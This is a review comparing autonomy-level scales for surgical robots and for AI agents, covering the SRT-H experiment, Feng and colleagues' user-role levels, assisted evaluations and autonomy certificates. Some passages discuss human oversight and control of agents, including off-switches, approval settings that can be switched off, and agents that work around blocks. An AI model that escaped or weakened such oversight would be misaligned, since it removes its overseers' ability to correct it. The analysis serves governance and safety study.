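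The disagreement is wider for machines that cut or destroy tissue themselves. *Surgery 4.0* (Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal, 2026) puts laser eye surgery and robotic bone milling at Level 4, and treats robotic radiosurgery, which destroys tumours with focused radiation, as the same kind of case. *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control* (Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues, 2019) rated similar machines lower.

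| Type of machine | Ficuciello and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Gumbs and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tele-operated arms | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bone-milling robots | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic radiosurgery | 3 | Excluded | 4 |

Lee and colleagues excluded radiosurgery because it needs no incision. They list no eye laser at Level 2 or 3, but the AquaBeam, which the FDA review puts at Level 2, is a close comparison. The surgeon maps out which prostate tissue to remove, and a robotic water jet removes it. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon also sets the parameters before the machine removes tissue by itself.

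This gap arises because the two groups use different criteria. Gumbs and colleagues rate what the IEC calls execution. They look at who performs the step that alters tissue, which in all their examples "is the machine and not the hand". Lee and colleagues also consider who generated the plan and who selected it. An eye laser scores high on execution but low on all aspects of decision-making.

Level 4 is too high for the laser and the milling robot under the published definitions, because both carry out a plan that a surgeon has set or validated. A Level 4 robot makes medical decisions under Yang and colleagues' definition and chooses the surgical plan under LASR's. *Surgery 4.0* describes Levels 2 to 4 only as increasing autonomy under supervision, so readers can't tell the levels apart.

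The two lower ratings for bone milling have a different cause. Ficuciello and colleagues rated ROBODOC, an earlier version of the TSolution One, at Level 2 because the surgeon designates a task and the robot performs it. The FDA review gave the TSolution One Level 3 because its planning software designs a procedure around the patient's anatomy. But ROBODOC also came with a planning workstation, so the level depends largely on whether the rater counts the planning software as part of the robot.

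Gumbs and colleagues place the cardiac pacemaker at Level 5 "in all but name". It works for years with no doctor involved, sensing the heartbeat, deciding when to act and acting. But it is nothing like Yang and colleagues' Level 5, a robot able to perform every procedure that a general surgeon can. Like SAE's airport shuttle, the pacemaker is highly independent within a very narrow job. The surgical scales can't show this because they have no equivalent of the operational design domain.

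### What the driving model misses in surgery

Some terms borrowed from the driving scale have a different meaning in the surgery scale. Both scales call Level 3 "conditional", but the person in the car stands by to take over, while the surgeon approves a plan before the robot starts. A hospital manager who knows the driving levels could easily misunderstand the surgeon's role.

J3016 also describes one task, driving, while an operation consists of several different ones. To remove a gallbladder, a surgical team must lift the liver out of the way, separate the gallbladder from its bed, isolate the duct and artery, and clip and cut them. A robot might do one of these unaided and only hold a camera during another. Yang and colleagues recognised the problem in their editorial, calling the range of medical tasks, environments and risks "practically limitless".

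LASR gives each robot the level of its most autonomous function, which hides how autonomous its other functions are. The CorPath GRX, used to treat blood vessels, is at Level 2 because it has a set of automated movements, but the doctor drives it with a joystick. The Senhance, a robot for abdominal surgery, is also at Level 2, and its automatic functions include moving the camera. Neither works much like the AquaBeam, which is also at Level 2 but removes tissue by itself. SAE avoids this problem by giving each feature its own level.

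Surgery differs from driving most in fallback. A car can often stop and wait in a minimal risk condition, but stopping is not generally safe in surgery, for example when an artery is half-clipped. Some procedures do allow a pause, and a milling robot can probably stop partway through a bone without immediate harm.

LASR deals with this by requiring more of the robot. At Level 4, the robot may ask the surgeon for help but must be able to complete the operation even if no help comes, whereas an SAE Level 4 car only has to reach a stable stop. The same level is therefore much harder to reach in surgery, so it is misleading to say, as Attanasio and colleagues do, that driving has reached Level 3 while commercial surgery is still at Level 0.

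A robot's surroundings also affect how hard its task is. Bone is rigid, so a robot can measure it beforehand and predict where it will be. Soft tissue moves with breathing and blood flow and changes shape when an instrument touches it. Milling bone and stitching intestine can both be Level 2, although stitching intestine is much harder to automate and supervise.

### A gallbladder experiment that fits no level well

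The best-known recent experiment in autonomous surgery was on soft tissue. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, 2025) reported that a robot completed part of a gallbladder removal on eight pig gallbladders without a surgeon's intervention. The organs were *ex vivo*, meaning outside the animals' bodies.

SRT-H is software that controls the arms of a da Vinci using two AI models. Every three seconds, the first model processes recent camera images and writes a short instruction in plain language, for example, to place the second clip on the left tube. The second model turns the instruction into movements. If something has gone wrong, the first model writes a correction instead, for example, to move the right arm further right.

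The team trained the models on about 18,000 short demonstrations using 34 pig gallbladders. In some demonstrations, the operator deliberately began with a mistake, such as a missed grasp, and then showed how to recover from it. Recovery matters because errors accumulate. The clipping and cutting phase has 17 steps, and a robot that got each one right 99% of the time but could never correct itself would complete all 17 only about 84% of the time.

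SRT-H completed all 17 steps on all eight gallbladders, none of which had been in its training data. It made mistakes and corrected them. Kim and colleagues show it aiming a clip at both tubes at once, then adjusting its aim to only one. It also worked when they added red dye to imitate blood. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the paper, the robot moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but took nearly 41% longer. People still loaded the clips and changed the tools.

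Eight successes are a small sample. A robot that fails on 30% of gallbladders would still succeed eight times in a row about 6% of the time. The experiment also used organs on a bench, which do not bleed or move with breathing, so it left out the emergencies in which a surgeon would most need to intervene.

The paper calls the result "step-level autonomy", but Axel Krieger, one of its authors, told the Guardian that it was "really a full procedure", as quoted in ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans*. The paper's wording is more accurate, since the robot performed only the clipping and cutting.

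SRT-H fits Level 2 on Yang and colleagues' scale, because a person starts a specific task and the robot carries it out. LASR is harder to apply. Its Level 2 covers "preprogrammed" actions, but SRT-H learned its movements from examples and adapts them. Level 3 requires the robot to propose strategies for a surgeon to approve. Nobody approved SRT-H's instructions before it acted on them, so in that respect it is more independent than a Level 3 robot. But a Level 4 robot plans an operation for the individual patient and can finish it whatever happens, while SRT-H followed a familiar sequence of steps on an isolated organ.

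Level 2 is the best single grade for this robot, but a description of what it did is more useful. It selected, executed and monitored its own actions during one phase, on removed organs, while people changed its tools. The case also shows that the level depends on how the hardware is used, because the same kind of arms are at Level 0 or 1 when a surgeon operates them.

### What the surgeon has to do at each level

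Ficuciello and colleagues wanted the levels to state the surgeon's duties as well as the robot's functions. They borrowed the idea of "meaningful human control" from the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners pointed out that a person who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on is not really in control. The person also needs enough information and time to make a judgement. From this they derived duties for the first four levels:

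- **Level 0:** the surgeon directs everything and checks that the robot's scaled or steadied movements match what they intended.
- **Level 1:** the surgeon must be able to override the robot's corrections, with enough time and information to decide whether to do so.
- **Level 2:** the surgeon watches the robot perform the task, hands off, and intervenes promptly if needed.
- **Level 3:** the surgeon must understand the robot's proposed strategies, compare them and decide in time whether to approve one.

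They stopped there because they considered Levels 4 and 5 too remote to discuss without speculating.

The surgeon's duties also vary within a level. A Level 1 robot may keep the tool out of forbidden regions that the surgeon has marked, or it may have learned to mark them itself. The surgeon has to check the robot's work more often if it marks the regions. At Level 2, supervising STAR on soft tissue takes more vigilance than supervising ROBODOC on bone. A hospital therefore could not write a supervision policy from the level alone.

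Ficuciello and colleagues also found a conflict in their own proposal. One reason to automate joining tiny blood vessels is to let less experienced surgeons offer an operation that few surgeons can do. But if only an expert can tell when the robot is making a mistake, less experienced surgeons cannot supervise it properly. Better training might help, though they leave open whether it would be enough.

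They also suggested a new level between 3 and 4 for emergencies. If an aneurysm bursts, a robot might stabilise the patient faster than a surgeon could review its plan. A robot at the new level could plan and perform a few such narrow tasks without approval. No such robot existed when they wrote. The suggestion is a useful exception to the assumption that more human control is always safer, but it depends on evidence that the robot does better than a surgeon in those emergencies.

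This is all an ethical argument about what surgeons ought to do, and the paper did not test whether they can do it. A duty to intervene promptly does little for a patient if the surgeon cannot notice the problem in time. These duties would still help a court or hospital decide whether a surgeon had neglected something, and they describe the surgeon's role in much more detail than the other surgical scales do.

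### What regulators and researchers gain

The FDA does not use autonomy levels to decide how strictly to examine a robot. It treated all 49 robots in the review as moderate-risk devices, and 44 of them went through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Critics worry about "predicate creep", where each new version differs a little from the last until the newest has little in common with the original. Autonomy levels could help a regulator notice when small changes have together moved the planning or the cutting from the surgeon to the machine.

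Lee and colleagues found clinical test data for all three Level 3 robots and three of the four at Level 2, but for only 13 of the 42 at Level 1. More autonomous robots may already come with more evidence, though seven robots at Levels 2 and 3 are too few to establish a pattern.

If a robot's autonomy level determined its regulatory route, makers would have a strong reason to argue for a lower level, as carmakers do with Level 2. Yang and colleagues cite an industry survey in which a device cost about $31 million to bring to market under 510(k) and $94 million under premarket approval, the strictest route. The editorial also warned that a robot at Level 5, and perhaps Level 4, would be practising medicine, which the FDA does not regulate. It suggested that the FDA could certify the machine while the medical profession licensed it, as it licenses human surgeons.

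A robot's autonomy level is a poor measure of risk. The hair-transplant robot is at Level 3 and the da Vinci, which surgeons use to remove cancerous prostates, is at Level 1, but few patients would think a hair transplant is the more dangerous operation. Lee and colleagues accept that risk depends on the procedure.

Researchers have gained more from the levels, mainly because reviewers can use them to sort hundreds of prototypes and see where the work is concentrated. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* found that experimental systems for soft tissue mostly aim at Levels 2 and 3, and that no Level 4 or 5 device was in clinical use by August 2026. This agrees with the FDA review and conflicts with *Surgery 4.0* only because *Surgery 4.0* defines Level 4 so loosely.

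Nagy and Haidegger add two more scales for comparing experiments, which rate the difficulty of the task and of the surroundings from 1 to 5. Many laboratories test their robots on peg transfer, a training exercise in which the robot moves small objects between pegs on a board. A robot that does this by itself is at Level 2, and so is SRT-H, but peg transfer scores 1 on both added scales, while SRT-H would score about 4 on both. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a 2026 review, likewise recommends that clinicians report several dimensions separately.

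## The levels proposed for AI agents

Since 2022, standards bodies, researchers and companies have proposed more than half a dozen autonomy scales for AI agents. Most have five or six levels, and several openly copy the driving levels. But they sort agents by different criteria, such as how much of the work the agent can do, who controls the program's next step, what the user still has to do, or who should answer for harm. The same agent can therefore be at Level 3 on one scale and Level 4 on another.

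### From tool to agent in "Levels of AGI"

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, proposed an early scale that later ones borrow from. Their main subject was artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system at least as capable as a person at most tasks, and they graded capability by comparing systems with skilled adults. A second scale, for autonomy, describes how the person and the AI work together:

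- **Level 0, no AI:** the person does everything.
- **Level 1, tool:** the person controls the task and uses AI for minor parts of it, such as checking grammar.
- **Level 2, consultant:** the AI does substantial work, such as summarising a set of documents, but only when a person calls on it.
- **Level 3, collaborator:** the person and the AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals.
- **Level 4, expert:** the AI leads, and the person gives guidance or does some of the subtasks.
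- **Level 5, agent:** the AI is fully autonomous.

Morris and colleagues thought SAE's standard set of levels had allowed "clear discussions of policy and progress" about self-driving cars, and they wanted the same for AGI. But their levels describe how a person and an AI work together, while SAE's describe how the driving task is divided between the driver and the car.

They also distinguished autonomy from capability. They argue that greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy but doesn't determine which level people should use. For example, even if cars could drive themselves anywhere, someone learning to drive would still need to do the driving.

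Some of their examples fit the levels poorly. For Level 4, where the AI is supposed to lead, they cite AI's use in scientific discoveries such as protein folding. But a biologist who submits a protein to a prediction program and reads the result is using it much as a Level 2 user would.

The name "agent" for Level 5 also no longer fits common usage. In a September 2025 revision of their paper, Morris and colleagues still listed autonomous personal assistants as "not yet unlocked", though by then companies were selling many supervised products as agents. In *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of ways to evaluate agents, Lassiter and Bent (2026) reprint the scale with a warning that most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

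### Scales adapted from the driving levels

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, set out to adapt SAE's scale to agents in general. Autonomy is one of four properties they grade, and they define it as the capacity to act without external direction or control. Its levels run from A.0 to A.5. At A.0, the system can act only as its principal (whoever it works for) dictates. It can do a single automated task at A.1, a range of tasks at A.2 and the majority of tasks at A.3. At A.4 it can do all tasks in certain circumstances, and at A.5 it can do all tasks without oversight.

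The principal has less to do at each higher level. At A.2 the principal must be ready to take control at any time, as a driver must at SAE's Level 2. At A.3 the agent needs the principal's input only for critical decisions.

The adaptation loses two things that make the driving levels precise. First, "all tasks" has no defined boundary, unlike the driving task. An agent that books every flight a company needs does all of its own job but very little of anyone else's, so its level depends on which tasks the rater counts. Second, an SAE Level 4 car provides its own fallback by stopping safely when it leaves its design conditions, whereas at A.4 the principal keeps oversight for those occasions. In that respect, A.4 is closer to SAE Level 3, and someone still needs to stand by despite the label "high autonomy".

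Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy, the top of the scale, undesirable unless the agent's effects are wholly contained, its abilities are limited and its behaviour reliably matches what people want.

*A Survey of Data Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) bases a narrower scale on J3016. A data agent manages, cleans or analyses data, for example by tuning a database or writing a report from a company's sales records. At L1 it answers questions, and a person runs and checks its suggestions. At L2 it carries out steps by itself within a sequence that a person has designed. At L3 it also designs the sequence, under supervision. At L4 it works unsupervised and looks for problems worth investigating. At L5 it invents new methods.

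This scale is easier to apply than Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's because it covers only one kind of work. The step from L2 to L3 is especially clear, because an outsider can ask who designed the sequence. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues thought the field was partway through that step. Unlike the earlier steps, the step from L4 to L5 is a change in capability, because people are already uninvolved at L4 and L5 differs only in how inventive the agent is.

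The international standard for AI terminology, ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), has seven levels. Levels 0 to 5 closely follow SAE's: no automation, assistance, partial automation, conditional automation, high automation and full automation. At Level 5, the system performs its whole mission without outside intervention. The standard reserves the word "autonomy" for Level 6, where a system can change its own goals or the domain it works in without outside control or oversight. By this definition, an agent that spends a week fixing software unaided is highly automated but not autonomous, because somebody else set its goal.

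### Who controls the program's next step

Engineers can also sort agents by looking at their code. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, use five levels that depend on how far the AI model controls the program's flow, meaning which steps the program runs and in what order. They adapted these levels from a 2024 scale by Roucher and colleagues, and the scale owes nothing to SAE. A program that handles a shop's email could be at any of the five:

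- **Simple processor:** the model summarises each email, and the program displays the summary. The model has no influence on what happens next.
- **Router:** the model decides whether an email is a complaint or an order, and the program follows one of two paths that a developer wrote.
- **Tool call:** the model chooses a function, such as looking up an order, and supplies the order number.
- **Multi-step agent:** the model looks up the order, checks the stock, issues a refund and decides when the job is finished.
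- **Fully autonomous agent:** the model writes new code for something no developer provided for, and runs it.

Mitchell and colleagues state who controls what at each level. With a tool call, for example, people determine which functions the program carries out, and the system determines how. With a multi-step agent, people control only which functions exist. This criterion is useful because anyone with access to the code can check it without relying on the maker's intentions.

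However, a person may have to approve the code that gives the model control before it runs. A coding assistant that writes a script and waits for a programmer's approval has the abilities of the top level, but the programmer can still stop every action.

The paper's main argument is that nobody should develop agents at the top level. The text describes these agents as systems that write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints", but the summary of the levels omits that phrase. Without it, the argument would rule out ordinary coding agents, which write and run code all the time. If the phrase is included, whether an agent belongs at the top level depends on what the constraints are, and the levels do not grade those.

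### The user's role, from operator to observer

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. The user is whoever makes the request, which may be another AI agent. The paper sorts agents by what is left for the user to do and names each level after the user's role. It builds on earlier human-centred scales, such as that of Morris and colleagues, and does not present its scale as an adaptation of SAE's.

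"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" treats autonomy as something a developer chooses, separately from the agent's capability. It also separates autonomy from agency, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask its user has more agency and less autonomy.

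To show that autonomy is a choice, Feng and colleagues vary only the agent's autonomy in their main example. The agent always shares a computer with its user and can operate the screen, browse the web, run code and write documents. The user always asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

At Level 1 the user is an operator. The user breaks the question into parts and decides to begin with a web search, and the agent suggests search terms. As the user reads, the agent summarises reports on request and looks for more on any concept the user highlights. Later the user downloads data and opens a code editor, where the agent suggests how to complete lines of code. The agent may propose actions, but it takes them only after the user agrees.

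At Level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, which the user edits directly. They split the work, with the agent reading and summarising reports while the user forms hypotheses and analyses the data. When the agent reaches an article behind a paywall, it notifies the user, who lets it skip the article. Both add their findings to a shared document. If the agent gets stuck in a loop or invents references, the user can take over at any time and finish the work by hand.

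At Level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent again drafts a plan, but the user can only ask for changes. In the example, the user wants to see the agent's research questions before it plans any data analysis, so the agent removes that step. As it works, it asks which topics deserve a closer look and checks with the user that its references are reliable. The user can comment on the draft, pause the agent, request changes to earlier work, and let it continue or repeat a step, but may have no way to take over from it.

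At Level 4 the user is an approver. Before the work starts, the user can specify which actions need approval, such as logging in to a website. The agent shows its plan but doesn't ask for comments. It chooses the data itself but contacts the user when it needs a password or a key for an analysis tool. If the user has no key, the agent changes the analysis. Before writing the report, it asks the user to confirm the format it has picked, a casual document in bullet points. A Level 3 agent might instead ask what the user wants from the report.

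At Level 5 the user is an observer. The agent plans the research, revises its questions, finds government data, analyses it, draws the charts and delivers a finished report. When blocked, it tries other solutions or works around the problem. The user can read a log of the agent's activity and shut it down with an emergency off-switch, but cannot give it any other input.

Feng and colleagues think Level 1 suits work where mistakes have serious consequences and expertise matters, and Level 4 suits jobs with many small, low-stakes decisions. They think the risks of Level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but that it could be justified in a closed environment where the agent cannot affect the outside world, or where a user's involvement would make the result worse.

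This is the most useful of the agent scales for product designers because it describes what the user can do at each level. However, three points are easy to misread.

Readers who know the driving levels are likely to misunderstand Level 3. SAE's Level 3 depends on a person who will take the wheel when the car signals them to. At Feng and colleagues' Level 3, the user "may" have no way to take over, and that wording leaves the line between Levels 2 and 3 unclear. In their example, the agent works on the user's computer, so the user could always close it and start again, but may have no way to take over work in progress.

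"Approver" is also a confusing name. It would naturally describe a programmer who has to approve every command, but Feng and colleagues count an agent that must consult its user before each action as having low autonomy. They use "approver" for a user who hears from the agent only when it is blocked or about to do something consequential. Product names are a poor guide for the same reason. OpenAI sold an agent called Operator, which Feng and colleagues put at Level 2.

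Finally, Feng and colleagues criticize earlier scales for suggesting that powerful capabilities matter only at the higher levels. This is a reasonable criticism of Mitchell and colleagues, whose levels rise with what the model can make the program do, but it is less fair to Morris and colleagues, who had already written that the best level need not be the highest a system can reach.

### Levels for security controls and for liability

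Jim Reavis runs the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body for the security of online computing. His *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) proposed six levels that deliberately echo SAE's. Most of them differ in what a person has to approve. At Level 0 the AI only gives information. At Level 1 a person approves each action, and at Level 2 a whole plan. At Level 3 the agent acts freely within set limits, so it might approve expenses of up to $1,000 and pass larger claims to a person. At Level 4 it works across a broad area while people watch for anything unusual, and at Level 5 it can set its own goals. Reavis considers Level 5 unsuitable for businesses today.

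These levels describe permission more directly than the others do. Reavis adds that permissions have to be technically enforced. A policy that an agent may change only test systems offers little protection if the agent can also access the live ones. The proposal is a blog post inviting discussion, and the Alliance had not adopted it as a standard. Reavis was unsure whether six was the right number of levels and whether a single agent should have different levels for different actions, as a car's features do under J3016.

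*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, uses five levels to help courts and insurers decide who is liable when an agent causes harm. It follows British law on automated vehicles, which moves responsibility from the person in the car to the companies behind it once the car is driving itself. The levels draw on the scales of Morris and Mitchell and their colleagues.

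Interface considers three things at each level: whether the agent's job is narrow or open-ended, whether the user or the system decides when and how it acts, and how much access it has to outside tools. Agents at Levels 1 and 2 do narrow tasks under close supervision, while those at Level 5 pursue broad goals with little human involvement.

The brief is less clear about the middle of the scale. In its summary, responsibility starts to move towards developers at Levels 3 and 4, but a later passage groups Level 3 with the levels at which users are in charge. Combining three criteria in one number also makes an agent hard to classify when the criteria suggest different levels, as with an agent that has full access to the web but asks before every step.

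| Scale | Levels | What separates them | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | 7 (0 to 6) | How much of its mission the system performs alone and, at the top, whether it can change its goals | Common terms for AI |
| Morris and colleagues | 6 (0 to 5) | How the person and the AI work together | Assessing risk alongside capability |
| Mitchell and colleagues | 5 | How far the model controls the program's flow | Weighing the benefits and risks of agents |
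| Feng and colleagues | 5 (1 to 5) | The user's role | Helping developers choose how autonomous to make an agent |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | 6 (A.0 to A.5) | How many tasks the agent can do without its principal | Matching oversight to the agent |
| Interface | 5 (1 to 5) | Breadth of the job, control over when and how the agent acts, and access to tools | Guiding decisions about liability |
| Zhu and colleagues | 6 (L0 to L5) | Who designs, performs and supervises the data work | Clarifying what data agents can do and who is responsible |
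| Reavis | 6 (0 to 5) | What a person has to approve | Choosing security controls |

The same level number means different things on different scales, so anyone who quotes an agent's level has to say which scale it comes from. Reavis's expenses agent, which approves small claims and refers large ones to a person, is at Level 3 on his scale. It is at Level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, because it contacts someone only when it reaches a decision it isn't allowed to make. Level 5 varies even more. It can mean an agent that sets its own goals (Reavis), one that invents new methods (Zhu and colleagues) or one that its user can control only by switching it off (Feng and colleagues).

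### The case for having levels

Several of these proposals rest on the success of J3016. Zhu and colleagues write that it "has proven effective in grounding public discourse, clarifying accountability, and guiding engineering roadmaps". They want a similar scale for data agents because that term covers everything from simple question-answering tools to systems that run whole projects. Users therefore trust some agents too much and others too little, and when an agent leaks data, it is unclear whether the operator or the vendor is liable. Reavis likewise calls the driving levels a "shared vocabulary that regulators, manufacturers, insurers, and consumers all understand".

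The history of the driving levels supports only part of this. The levels gave specialists common words for who does what, but Seppelt and colleagues' survey suggested that consumers understand them less well. The claim about accountability is the weakest, since the Level 2 label did not settle who was to blame for Walter Huang's death. The Defense Science Board also complained that earlier scales made poor roadmaps.

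Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make a better argument, because it doesn't depend on how well the driving levels worked. They write that without gradations, rules may treat very different agents alike, "creating either unnecessary barriers or dangerous oversight gaps". A program that follows fixed steps needs less checking than one that chooses its own. This is a good reason to sort agents, but it doesn't show that they should be sorted by autonomy alone. Reavis himself points out that a Level 3 agent whose actions are easy to undo is much less risky than a Level 3 agent that makes payments.

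### Who uses the scales

Researchers have used two of the scales to decide what counts as an agent. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 widely used products, from chat applications to tools for automating office work. To be included, a product needed to reach at least A.3, or "intermediate" autonomy, on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale. The index treats this as equivalent to Level 2 on Feng and colleagues' scale, where user and agent plan and work together.

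That conversion is debatable. An agent that does most of the work and asks for input on critical decisions sounds more like Level 3, where the user is a consultant. Setting the minimum at Level 3 might have excluded some products. Kevin Feng worked on both the scale and the index, so the index is not independent evidence that others find the scale useful.

Liu and colleagues also use Feng and colleagues' levels in their risk tiers, but in practice few Level 2 agents would qualify for the lowest tier. One of the twelve risk dimensions separately grades human supervision, and an agent scores low on it only if a person is involved in every action. A Level 2 agent does some work by itself, so it should score medium, and one medium score is enough to put the whole agent in the medium tier.

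Other organisations have kept the idea of levels but added a second scale. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework written for use inside a large company, has five levels for what an agent can do and another five for what the company allows it to do. An agent at the third capability level resembles a junior operator, and one at the fourth resembles a senior operator. The company considers an agent's capability level when setting its permission level, but may give it less freedom than it could handle.

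*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), written for regulated industries, pairs Feng and colleagues' levels with five levels of agency, which measure how far an agent's actions reach. It puts reversibility on the agency scale because a manager's approval does not make a deleted file easier to recover.

In medicine, *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) draws on both the driving and the surgical levels but uses only three. At the first, a clinician confirms every decision. At the second, the agent organises the work and a clinician reviews it before acting. No current system fully reaches the third.

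The OECD, an international organisation that advises governments on policy, offers them a simpler scheme. As Lassiter and Bent summarise it, the system either only makes recommendations, acts if a person approves, acts unless a person stops it, or acts without human involvement. The second and third options are essentially levels 5 and 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale.

In January 2026, Reavis estimated that most organisations deploying agents had no formal classification of autonomy. The estimate is rough because he based it on industry surveys and conversations with practitioners.

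The EU's AI Act (2024) describes an AI system as one designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", meaning some degree of independence from human involvement, but it does not define those levels. As Interface notes, the Act's stricter duties depend mainly on what a system is for, such as hiring or law enforcement, or on how capable a general-purpose model is. Software that ranks job applicants for a manager and software that rejects them by itself can therefore both count as high-risk.

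The Act does require human oversight of high-risk systems to be in proportion to the risks, the context and the "level of autonomy". The law doesn't define that level, so a company has to judge it. The company could use one of these scales to explain its judgement, but the Act doesn't oblige a regulator to accept it.

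## Checking what a level measures

A company that has to judge an agent's "level of autonomy" under the EU's AI Act must first decide what it is judging. A level may describe what an agent is able to do, what it may do without asking, how much it does in everyday use, or how many kinds of task it covers. (For cars, SAE chose something else again, the maker's design intent.)

An agent can rate differently on what it is able to do, what it is allowed to do, what it does in practice and how wide a range of tasks it handles. Suppose a firm has an agent for supplier invoices. The agent is able to match an invoice to an order, spot a wrong total and pay the supplier. The firm allows it to pay bills under $500 without asking. In practice, the accounts staff stop it after the matching and make most payments themselves, out of habit. The agent handles only invoices.

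| Measure | Question | What can change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What is the agent able to do without help? | A new model or tool |
| Permission | What may it do without asking? | A decision by the developer, the company or the user |
| Use | How much does it do between human inputs? | People's habits and the work they give it |
| Breadth | How many kinds of task does it cover? | A wider job, or the tools for one |

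A better model might increase this agent's capability without changing its permission, and a manager could raise the $500 limit while the software stayed the same.

### Scales that mix the measures

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count tasks at the lower levels of their scale, but at A.5 the agent also works "without oversight or control", so the measure shifts from breadth to permission by the top level. If the firm stopped supervising its invoice agent, the agent would stay near the bottom because it would still do only one kind of work. It would rank below a general assistant whose user makes every critical decision.

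Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also grade generality on a separate scale, so a versatile agent's breadth counts twice. They call autonomy a capacity but say an agent can reach higher levels only with less oversight, even though an agent doesn't lose a capacity when someone is watching it.

Lassiter and Bent are more consistent. They define autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without outside guidance and treat it as one of several capabilities to test. That suits a researcher comparing agents, but a buyer can't learn from it whether the agent asks before it spends money.

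### Testing Feng's scale against its own claim

Feng and colleagues claim that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. This works well in one direction, because a developer can always make a capable agent stop and ask.

Giving a weak agent high autonomy is harder than restricting a capable one. A developer can remove every means of helping the weak agent, but it will then fail. Feng and colleagues' description of Level 5 also assumes some competence, because the agent has to solve or get round whatever blocks it. As they point out, a less capable agent can still run by itself on simple, well-defined tasks, but this means developers can choose the level freely only for tasks the agent can already handle.

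The separation is weakest in the test that Feng and colleagues propose for assigning a level, which they call an assisted evaluation. The agent works through benchmark tasks while a user, who may be a person or another AI agent, stands by to help. The tester chooses a score, T, that counts as success. The test then runs as follows:

1. The agent attempts the tasks with no help. If it scores at least T on all the main tasks, it is Level 5.
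2. If it falls short, it tries again with a user who gives only the help typical of Level 4, such as approving or rejecting an action. The user keeps a log of this help.
3. If it still falls short, the user adds the help typical of Level 3, such as feedback on the plan, and continues down the levels until the agent reaches T.
4. The tester reads the log and assigns the level whose description best fits the help the user gave.

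An agent at Level 1 would need five rounds, so Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the tester expects and moving up or down from there. They only sketch the procedure and do not report having tried it.

A developer might set an agent to ask before each action, even though it could pass every task alone. The agent then has low autonomy by Feng and colleagues' definition. In round one, nobody answers its questions. If it waits for a reply, it fails and the tester moves to round two, where the user approves everything and the agent passes. That result points to Level 4. The tester would have to read the log carefully, with its hundreds of approvals, to see that the agent behaves more like Level 1. If the agent carries on when nobody replies, or the tester switches off its questions to make round one possible, it passes alone and is rated Level 5.

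The test therefore mostly measures capability. It finds the least help an agent needs, while the definition concerns how much involvement the developer has designed in. The level also depends on the choice of T. An agent that scores 85% alone and 95% with approvals is Level 5 if T is 80% and Level 4 if T is 90%, with the same design.

The idea is still worth keeping, because ordinary benchmarks don't show how much help an agent needs. A tester who also wanted to measure the design could run the agent as its developer ships it, with a user available from the start, and record how often it asks and whether it ever acts without an answer. The tester should report those findings separately from how much help the agent needs.

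### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose using levels in autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. An outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, would issue it.

To get a certificate, a developer would submit a working copy of the agent with an "autonomy case", an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The outside body would run its own private tests, then issue the certificate or ask for changes. Other developers could check the certificates when deciding which agents to combine, because a team of only Level 1 agents would wait for instructions and a team of Level 5 agents might be hard to steer or audit.

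A change to the agent or its surroundings can void the certificate. Feng and colleagues give the examples of a new tool that can alter a database and a move from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. Either could affect the points at which the agent involves its user. The developer would have to apply again, though a minor update might get a quicker review.

Certifying commercial agents would be difficult. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company's coding agent, Claude Code, improves daily, and users can switch off the default requirement to approve each action. A certificate for such a product would have to specify which updates matter and which settings it covers. Certification also conflicts with the assisted evaluation, because an outside body that relied on that evaluation might refuse a Level 2 certificate to an agent designed for Level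 2 if the agent could pass without help.

Some AI companies' safety policies treat an agent's ability to complete certain tasks alone, such as earning money, as a warning sign. Feng and colleagues rightly point out that an agent that needs one click of approval to earn the money is hardly safer. Their example also counts against using levels to measure risk, since that click may be the only difference between a Level 4 agent and a Level 5 one.

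### Scoring autonomy from code

Another approach is to read an agent's program without running it. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, scored agents from their orchestration code, which passes text to and from the AI model and connects the model to its tools. This is cheaper than a live test and avoids the risk of the agent doing damage during one.

They studied applications that use AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, and scored each one as lower, middle or higher on five attributes:

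- **Actions:** the agent can only converse, can use a fixed set of tools, or can run any code.
- **Environment:** it works under tight limits, inside a container that protects the host computer, or with open access to the internet and the computer it runs on.
- **Orchestration:** its steps follow a fixed order, vary up to a limit, or have no limit.
- **Human in the loop:** it always consults the user, consults them only about when to stop, or never does.
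- **Observability:** the user gets a dashboard or explanations, there are only logs, or there is no record at all.

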